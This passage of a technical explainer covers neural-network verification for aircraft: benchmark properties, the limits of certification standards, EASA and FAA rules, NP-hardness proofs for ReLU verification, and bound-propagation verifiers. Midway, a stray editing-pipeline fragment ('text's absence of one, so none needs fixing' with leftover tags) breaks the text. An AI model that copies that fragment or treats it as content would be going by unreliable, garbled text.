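The training data also limit the proof's scope. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second covers the 200-metre stretch in 40 seconds, so the guarantee, which has no time limit, assumes that the rest of the runway looks much the same. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work and used no images from a real camera. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits. This removed 36 percent of the possible latent values, although by their measure the generator covered the training images nearly as well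 as before.

An aircraft could also carry a monitor that detects images unlike anything in the training data. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists such monitors as useful tools, alongside formal methods. Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier that has put forward one of its own networks for verification.

### The remaining life of a bearing

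The Collins network estimates remaining useful life, meaning how much longer a component such as a bearing will last. Airlines often replace parts on a fixed schedule, and a good estimate would let them wait until a part needs replacing. The input is a series of recent sensor measurements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes three versions of different sizes, which use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs.

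Collins proposed three kinds of property. To illustrate them, suppose the network predicts that a bearing with a latest vibration reading of 2.0 will last another 200 hours. The hours and readings are invented, but the percentages are within the benchmark's ranges.

- **Robustness:** small measurement errors should not change the estimate much. Let four readings each vary by up to 10 percent, so that the vibration reading lies anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2. The estimate must stay between 190 and 210 hours. The benchmark varies between 2 and 16 readings by 5 to 40 percent.
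- **Monotonicity:** a more worn bearing should not get a longer life. Let the vibration reading rise by up to 20 percent, to 2.4. The estimate must not exceed 200 hours.
- **If-then ranges:** certain readings should lead to an estimate within a known range. If vibration is between 4 and 5 and temperature is between 90 and 110 °C, the estimate must be between 0 and 50 hours. Wider input ranges make the query harder.

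An engineer can write these conditions because each input is a measurement with a unit, and the physics of wear indicates which way the estimate should move when the input changes. This doesn't work for individual camera pixels, because nobody can say whether making one pixel brighter should turn an aircraft left or right.

The first two properties are weak on their own. A network that predicts 200 hours for every bearing is robust and never violates monotonicity. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, which constrain how the estimator behaves without defining the right answer. The constant network would violate only the if-then property, and only if someone chose ranges in which 200 hours is wrong.

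Robustness and monotonicity are also local in this benchmark. The monotonicity query compares each higher reading with the starting point, whose estimate is already known, so one copy of the network is enough. The query doesn't compare the higher readings with one another, so the estimate could fall to 150 hours at a reading of 2.2 and climb back to 190 at 2.4 without violating the condition.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) considered requirements that apply to all inputs. To make the task manageable, they checked these requirements only locally, around the points in a test data set, by combining computed bounds with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They left open how closely a collection of local proofs approximates the global property.

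### Why software assurance fits networks badly

Airborne software normally has to follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. It assigns software to levels according to the harm a failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. The standard has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011, so proof is not new in aviation, and the difficulty lies in two other checks.

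One is traceability, which in conventional software means linking each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers can then spot code that has no requirement behind it and may not belong. No single weight in an ACAS Xu network implements "turn when an intruder is directly ahead", because training sets all the weights together. Cofer therefore calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for networks.

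The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some branch of a program, that branch may contain an unintended function. This measure is almost useless for a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 percent coverage.

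The small network from the first section, which approximates the larger of two numbers, shows why. Its program multiplies, adds and applies max(0, z). The test input (4, 9) makes two ReLUs active and one inactive, so this one test runs every line and both branches of the maximum. The network passes the test but breaks its specification at (10, 0). The fault is in the weights, which the program treats as data.

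Testing every activation pattern instead of every line of code is infeasible for all but tiny networks. This leaves a gap in the safety argument, because traceability and coverage are two of the main ways to show that software does nothing unintended. A formal proof could fill part of that gap. Cofer describes how Collins used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network turned away from an intruder flying dangerously close in the same direction, as intended, but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

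### What EASA and Collins concluded

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins examined this option together and published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* in April 2023. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the evidence that a training process has produced a network that meets its requirements. According to EASA's summary of the report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help meet several key certification objectives by checking a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The practical demonstration used the bearing network.

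In Cofer's account of aviation practice, "stability" means what verification researchers usually call local robustness, and concerns small changes around a data point. "Robustness" instead concerns inputs near the limits of the conditions engineers designed the system for.

EASA announced that the project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with its objectives. A means of compliance is a way of showing an authority that a product meets a requirement. ForMuLA is a research report, however, and creates no rule. It recommends no particular method or tool, and it concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks with many inputs. The demonstration was also undemanding, because the estimates support maintenance on the ground. Collins also had a commercial interest in the project, which Cofer's slides describe as "positioning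 Collins as a tech leader in the area".

Cofer concludes from the size limit that a developer could start with a network whose failure would do little harm, since the assurance process then requires little scrutiny of how the software works inside. Another option is a simple network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. In Cofer's view, such a network might qualify for any level up to A if the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal proof, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. On this view, ACAS Xu is a better candidate than the taxiing controller, which relies on perception, the task for which networks are most useful but also hardest to verify.

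### EASA's rules

EASA does not require formal proof but treats it as possible evidence. It is still drafting its rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It has also been developing its ideas in a series of concept papers. It published Issue 2 in March 2024 and in June 2026 opened a consultation on Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

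These papers set objectives for developers. One objective is to provide quantifiable bounds on how well a network generalises to new inputs, and others concern its performance and the quality of its data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers must use to meet such objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as among the techniques that European authorities are still exploring as acceptable means of compliance.

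In a paper prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence, including robustness testing, that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions. The paper recommends that the amount of evidence match the risk, and it doesn't mention formal methods.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications that contain no learned component at level A or B. A proof would be most valuable at those levels, but for now even a complete proof would not get a network approved there.

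### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no general rule that requires or forbids proof. It wants to learn from individual applications before it writes broader standards. When a product raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method of compliance and record it in an issue paper.

Collins went through this process with a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The network is level D because it only gives advice that pilots can ignore. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and submitted test results on its accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among this evidence. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper.

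We can infer little from this precedent about more critical functions, because level D software needs relatively little evidence. A future applicant could propose a proof as part of its evidence, but the FAA would have to decide whether to accept it. Research for the agency continues, including a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE, on an approach based on "overarching properties", which are general qualities that a system must have regardless of how its developers built it.

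### The joint standard

Both authorities expect to rely on a forthcoming standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, has been working on it since 2019.

The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need, is due in June 2027.

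Neither the working group's page nor the outline of the standard that Cofer presented in 2023 mentions proof. The outline calls for developers to show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour by examining its generalisation, stability and robustness. Under that outline, a developer could meet the stability objective with a verifier, dense testing or both.

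## Encoding a logic problem in a network: why exact verification is NP-hard

Network size has limited every use described so far, from the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network to the large networks for which EASA and Collins judged the tools not yet ready. Better verifiers have raised the limit considerably since 2017, but part of it comes from the problem itself. In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as a well-known logic problem that no known algorithm solves quickly on every input. Other researchers have since repaired two mistakes in the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

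### 3-SAT, NP and coNP

The logic problem is called 3-SAT. It concerns variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true, and a formula joins clauses with "and". For example, the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

is true whenever b is true. 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of truth values makes a given formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all is hopeless for a formula with 100 variables.

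Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how solving time grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning in time at most a fixed power of the length, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because the evidence can be a list of truth values for its variables. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such evidence.

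A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

To show that verification is NP-hard, it is enough to translate 3-SAT formulas into networks, because anyone with a fast verifier could then also solve 3-SAT fast. Translating networks into formulas would show only that verification is no harder than 3-SAT.

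### Turning clauses into ReLUs

Katz and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value of a literal is x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation. For each clause, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three literals. If all three are false, their sum is 0 and y = 0. If exactly one is true, y = 1. If two or three are true, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs zero, so y is still 1. The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 and could make up for two false clauses elsewhere.

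The last layer adds up the clause outputs. In a formula with m clauses, the total is m exactly when every clause is true. The property to verify is therefore that the output never equals m, and any satisfying assignment is a counterexample. Each clause needs only one ReLU, so the network is quick to build.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

This works as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, but the query also allows every value in between. Consider the formula that contains all eight possible clauses on the variables a, b and c, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c). No assignment satisfies it, because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. For instance, setting a and c to true and b to false makes (not a or b or not c) false.

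| Input (a, b, c) | Clause outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| any of the eight true/false assignments | seven are 1, one is 0 | 7 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | seven are 1, one is 0.6 | 7.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | all eight are 1 | 8 |

At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) every literal has the value 0.5, so every clause sums to 1.5 and outputs 1. A verifier would correctly answer "sat", and anyone relying on the translation would wrongly conclude that the formula has a satisfying assignment. Inputs that satisfy all eight clause units fill a sixth of the cube.

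Linear constraints on the inputs can't exclude these points, because any set they describe that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. The network itself has to do it. For each input x, the 2017 preprint adds the unit

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small positive number, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues state that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But take x = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. Both terms are zero, and zero lies in the permitted range. In fact the unit excludes nothing, since its output is ε at x = 0 and x = 1 and smaller everywhere in between. The preprint's full query therefore still accepts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the eight-clause formula.

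Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out this mistake and replace the unit with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which must equal zero. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, that distance is ½ only at the two ends, while x = 0.5 gives −0.5 and fails. The repair is smaller than it looks. It is the preprint's unit with ε set to ½, except that the first two terms must now reach the top of the permitted range instead of lying anywhere inside it. Katz and colleagues fixed the unit in a slightly different way in a journal version of their paper.

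With the repaired unit, the eight-clause formula becomes a network with 14 ReLUs, one for each clause and two for each variable. Only the eight true/false inputs pass the forcing units, and each gives a total of 7, so the query is unsatisfiable, like the formula. If we delete the clause (not a or b or not c), the input (1, 0, 1) satisfies the remaining seven clauses, and the query becomes satisfiable.

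### An activation pattern as evidence

The second mistake was in the argument that verification is in NP, which requires a short piece of evidence for every query that has a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself, since anyone can run the network on it and check the result. Sälzer and Lange object that the inputs are real numbers. The original proof does not rule out a query whose only counterexamples have so many digits that no algorithm could read them in polynomial time.

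Their own proof uses the activation pattern as evidence. This takes one bit per ReLU, or 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. For each ReLU marked active, require that its weighted sum is at least zero and that its output equals the sum.
2. For each ReLU marked inactive, require that its weighted sum is at most zero and that its output is zero.
3. Add the conditions on the inputs and outputs from the query.
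4. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

Any solution to the linear program is a counterexample. If the query has a counterexample, its activation pattern gives a linear program that has a solution. A complete verifier does the same calculation at the end of each chain of case splits. The difficulty lies in choosing among the patterns, since the linear program for each one is easy to solve.

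Verification takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have, because k ReLUs lead to at most 2ᵏ linear programs. In practice, only unstable neurons count towards k, so verifiers rely heavily on quick bounds to identify the stable ones.

Sälzer and Lange's later paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also filled the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Every satisfiable query therefore has a counterexample whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the query, so Katz and colleagues were right to use a counterexample as evidence, even though their proof was incomplete. The same reasoning covers every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces.

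### Finding a counterexample and proving safety

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. The complement of this problem, deciding whether a network is safe, is coNP-complete.

Deciding whether a query is satisfiable takes as long as deciding whether it is unsatisfiable, because an algorithm for one also decides the other if we swap its answers. But the two answers need different evidence. A verifier can support "sat" with an input that satisfies the query. Nobody knows a form of evidence for "unsat" that is short for every query, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A verifier can record its case splits along with a short proof that each remaining case is contradictory, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. An authority that wants to confirm safety without trusting the verifier may therefore have to check a very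 long proof.

These hardness results apply to complete verifiers. Sound verifiers that may answer "unknown", including relaxation methods such as CROWN, can be fast on every query, but their bounds can't always be tight. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that estimating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. This is because it is NP-hard to decide whether the largest output is zero or positive, and any such estimate would decide it. Unless P = NP, every fast bounding method must therefore be extremely loose on some networks.

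### Which restrictions make the problem easy

The networks in these proofs are odd, and researchers have studied whether natural restrictions exclude them. The table lists restrictions they have studied, all in exact arithmetic.

| Restriction | What can still grow | Deciding whether a counterexample exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | inputs, length of the weights | polynomial time |
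| One hidden layer, one output, a separate range for each input | inputs, ReLUs | NP-complete |
| Weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive | inputs, ReLUs | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of inputs and of hidden layers | ReLUs per layer | polynomial time, but the power grows with the number of inputs |
| One input between 0 and 1, four ReLUs per layer | layers | NP-complete |
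| One input between 0 and 1, one ReLU per layer | layers | polynomial time |
| Small random noise on every weight and bias | inputs, ReLUs | no polynomial average time for every network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP |

### One hidden layer and one output

The network built so far has a separate output for each forcing unit. Sälzer and Lange fold everything into a single hidden layer and a single output. For each variable x, the network adds

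max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½),

and for each clause it subtracts

max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

With n variables, the added terms sum to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The subtracted terms are all zero only if every clause is satisfied. The output can therefore equal n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. For the eight-clause formula, the output would have to reach 1.5 at a satisfying assignment, but it never exceeds 0.5.

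This query requires only that each input lie between 0 and 1 and that the output equal a given number. A local robustness query also gives each input its own range, so restricting inputs in this way does not avoid NP-hardness.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem also stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1, although their proof uses more layers.

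*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the difficulty doesn't depend on a special choice of input set. Proving safety for these networks is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some point and all inputs close enough to it. Reducing the distance δ in a local robustness query therefore doesn't remove the worst case, because someone could build a network that encodes the whole logic problem in the smaller neighbourhood. For ordinary networks a smaller δ usually does help, as it did in the ACAS Xu experiments, because more ReLUs then keep one state across the neighbourhood.

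### Few inputs

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input per variable, but an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier could list all the network's linear regions and solve a linear program in each.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this layer by layer. Each ReLU in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and n cuts divide a d-dimensional space into at most roughly nᵈ pieces. Inside each piece, the sums in the second layer are again linear in the input, so its ReLUs also make flat cuts, and the same happens in each later layer. For k hidden layers of up to n ReLUs each, the running time is nᵏᵈ multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the query.

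For any fixed k and d this is polynomial, but the exponent can be very large. A single hidden layer with 300 ReLUs and five inputs has at most about 2×10¹⁰ regions, which a computer could work through. For the actual ACAS Xu layout of six layers with 50 ReLUs each, the factor nᵏᵈ is 50³⁰, or about 9×10⁵⁰.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. For a network with n = 1,000 ReLUs in one hidden layer and d = 10 inputs, an algorithm that takes nᵈ steps would take 10³⁰, while one that takes 2ᵈn³ would take about 10¹². Problems with algorithms of the second kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. This rules out such an algorithm unless the class W[1] contains only fixed-parameter tractable problems, which most researchers consider unlikely. They presented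 the result, which answered a question open since 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

Froese and colleagues start this proof from a graph problem instead of 3-SAT, because the network must have few inputs. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether we can pick one node of each colour so that an edge joins every pair of picked nodes. The network has just one input per colour, and the value of that input determines which node we pick.

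Suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8. The network contains narrow spikes, each made of three ReLUs, that rise to 1 at one value and are zero a short distance away. One set of spikes adds 1 to the score if the red input is 1 or 2, and another adds 1 if the blue input is 4 or 8. If an edge joins nodes 2 and 4, another spike adds 1 when the two inputs sum to 6. The numbers are chosen so that each sum of a red and a blue number (here 5, 6, 9 or 10) identifies one pair of nodes.

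With three colours, the output can reach 6 if a suitable choice of nodes exists, because the nodes contribute three points and the edges contribute three. Otherwise, the output is at most 5. A verifier that could quickly tell these cases apart would also solve the graph problem quickly.

Froese and colleagues found a more favourable result for the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Knowing this constant gives a robustness guarantee around every input at once. Computing it is NP-hard in general, even with one hidden layer. But if no weight after the first layer is negative, the network computes a convex function, which makes the constant easier to compute. If we measure a change by the largest change to any single input value, as is usual for local robustness, 2ᵈ linear programs are enough for a network with d input values. That is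 32 programs for five values, but far too many to solve for an image.

### Narrow networks with a single input

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs in each hidden layer, if depth is unlimited.

A single number has to store all the truth values. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment (true, false, true) becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. The network extracts the digits one at a time and evaluates the clauses in sequence, so it is very deep instead of wide.

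Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and a ReLU network's output can't jump. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1, so the network's output can change gradually between 0.5 and 0.75.

As with the forcing unit, the construction has to exclude inputs that don't represent an assignment, such as 0.6. A small subnetwork with two ReLUs per layer does this. When applied n times in a row, it outputs zero only for inputs very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes.

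At the other extreme, a network with one ReLU per layer computes a function that only rises or only falls and has few pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. Whether verification also takes polynomial time with two or three ReLUs per layer is an open question.

A follow-up from November, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, concerns a network of the same width that runs again and again on its own output. This resembles a closed-loop system in which one network stands for both the controller and the machine. The question is whether the system can reach a given set of states, and the answer depends on how the query limits the number of steps:

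- If the limit is at most polynomial in the length of the query, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the query gives the limit as an ordinary binary number, so that a few more digits allow vastly more steps, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for exponential time, and it is known to contain problems outside P. The hardness here is therefore certain and doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.
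- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every such network.

This last result is a good reason to search for invariants and certificates, as in the docking proof described earlier. Such a search can succeed for a particular controller even though no method can succeed for all controllers.

### Random noise on every weight

Hard networks might depend on an exact alignment of their weights that small changes would destroy. Smoothed analysis gives a similar explanation for why the simplex method is fast in practice. The method can take exponential time on specially built problems, but its average time becomes polynomial when a little random noise is added to the numbers in any problem.

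Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that verification doesn't benefit in the same way. In this model, an adversary picks a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy values are clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded to a fixed number of binary digits. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has an average running time polynomial in the network size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every network the adversary might pick. The proof assumes that NP contains problems that no fast randomised algorithm can solve. It works for σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU has at most three inputs.

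The network in this proof has four ReLUs per clause. For a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it adds

⅔ · [max(0, q₁ − ½) + max(0, q₂ − ½) + max(0, q₃ − ½)] − max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. At a true/false input, this is ⅓ if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the network needs no separate forcing units. The largest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is therefore

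max = (m − u*)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For the eight-clause formula, m = 8 and u* = 1, so the maximum is 7/3, compared with 8/3 for a satisfiable formula of the same size. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which defeated the first version of the translation, gives only −4/3.

In a large network, the noise from thousands of weights adds up and would hide a difference of ⅓. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. The gap now grows in proportion to m, as does the total effect of the noise, but at σ = 2⁻¹¹ the gap is larger. The probability that noise changes the correct answer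 is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04 percent for the smallest formulas in the proof, which have 64 clauses.

The noise in this theorem is small, and an adversary still chooses the worst starting network. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise can't help a particular verifier.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis used to support

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but it doesn't determine how slow an algorithm has to be. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is not polynomial, yet for n = 10,000 it needs only 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for one that takes 2ⁿ. To prove sharper limits, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning time in which the exponent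 grows more slowly than n.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed that if the hypothesis is true, essentially the full number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time, and listing all linear regions is "essentially optimal". Froese, Grillo and Skutella drew a similar conclusion about checking whether two different inputs to a layer can produce the same output. For a layer with m ReLUs, they considered an existing method's running time of 2ᵐ essentially the best possible.

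The hypothesis was still an open conjecture when Froese, Grillo and colleagues wrote in September 2026, but it has since turned out to be false. *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted it, in work released on 26 October. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, says the refutation came with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found.

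These arguments therefore no longer show that listing regions is close to the best possible method, though it may still be. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still hold, because the translations from 3-SAT and the graph problem don't use the hypothesis. The interpretation of W[1]-hardness is slightly less secure, because it assumes that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. Most researchers still believe this, but they can no longer support it by saying that the hypothesis implies it, since the hypothesis is false.

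The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier. Because verification is in NP, one can translate a query into a 3-SAT formula and run a new algorithm on it. But the formula has to represent the weights and every step of the arithmetic in binary, so it has far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Suppose an ACAS Xu query became a formula with a million variables. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would then need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ sub-problems that case splitting needs at worst.

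### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness theorems concern the worst case. Under the stated assumptions, no algorithm is fast on every network. The proofs construct networks whose weights encode a hard problem, so the theorems don't predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues noted in 2017 that solvers for logic problems often perform reasonably despite the same worst case, and Reluplex did so on most of the ACAS Xu queries.

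Trained networks may be easier to analyze than the worst case. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that counting a network's linear regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer, under a standard assumption. But they cite evidence from Hanin and Rolnick that trained networks have fewer regions. They suggest that this might allow faster algorithms, but leave the question open.

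For now, experiments are a better guide than the theorems, and the 2026 verification competition tested verifiers on both trained networks and networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, while the software that runs a network rounds its numbers. But if P and NP differ, the theorems do rule out a complete verifier that is guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every network. A developer who needs a proof by a certain date therefore has to plan for the verifier running out of time.

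## The 2026 verification competition: which networks can be verified now

In July 2026, 13 verifiers attempted the 3,373 queries in the main track of the annual verification competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 93.8 percent. Some of the networks have millions of weights, and most queries had a time limit of a few minutes or less. Case splits alone could not achieve this, so the leading verifiers first compute bounds on a network's output that take little compute, and split only where those bounds are too loose to settle the query.

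### From interval bounds to one case split

The two-ReLU network from the first section shows how the main kinds of bound compare:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The property is y − x ≤ 0.25. It holds, because y always equals x. Call the two ReLUs u and v again.

Interval bounds, the simplest method, record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here u and v both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. Since −x is also at most 1, the method concludes that y − x ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 0.25, because the method ignores that u reaches 1 only at x = 1 and −x reaches 1 only at x = −1.

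The triangle relaxation keeps part of the link between a ReLU's input and its output. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it:

u ≥ 0, u ≥ x, u ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The constraints on v are the same with −x in place of x. All the constraints are linear, so linear programming can find the largest y − x they allow, which is 0.5. This maximum occurs at x = 0, where the triangle allows u = 0.5 and v = 0, although u = 0 in the real network.

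text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Solving a linear program over every ReLU in a large network is slow. Most leading tools use a faster approach called bound propagation, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes. One version, CROWN, keeps two straight lines for each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is λ times the ReLU's weighted sum, where the slope λ can be any number between 0 and 1.

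CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid. In the example, y contains +u and −v, so an upper bound on y − x needs the upper line for u and the lower line for v:

y − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + λx − x = 0.5 + (λ − 0.5)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + |λ − 0.5|. This bound is 1 when the slope λ is 0 or 1, and 0.5 when λ is one half, which is as good as the triangle. An extension called α-CROWN improves the slopes by following gradients, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

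None of these bounds is below 0.25, but the case split from the first section is enough, because y − x is exactly 0 in each half.

| Method | Upper bound on y − x | Proves y − x ≤ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 | no |
| Bound propagation with slope 0 or 1 | 1 | no |
| Bound propagation with the best slope | 0.5 | no |
| Triangle relaxation with linear programming | 0.5 | no |
| One case split | 0 | yes |

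### Why better relaxations do not remove the need to split

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that no convex relaxation, however tight, can make splitting unnecessary for every network. A convex relaxation contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This makes it quick to optimise over, but also forces it to include values that the network can't produce.

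The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, which gives a loose bound even for the maximum of two numbers. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes this maximum, so its output is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives an output of 1.5 when both inputs are 1. A relaxation that handles the ReLU and x₂ together gives the exact bound of 1.

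Mao and colleagues then show that even the best relaxation of this stronger kind fails on other networks. In their example, the first layer turns a square of inputs into a set of pairs (u₁, u₂). The set contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which a convex relaxation has to include. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is never below 1 for pairs the first layer can produce, but it is 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation's lower bound is too low by at least 1. Multiplying the last weights by 1,000 makes this error 1,000 times larger.

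The proof extends to relaxations that cover several layers at once, up to any fixed fraction less than one of the network's depth. Unlike the NP-hardness results in the previous section, it doesn't assume that P and NP differ. It shows that each such relaxation fails on some network, but not that it fails on every network.

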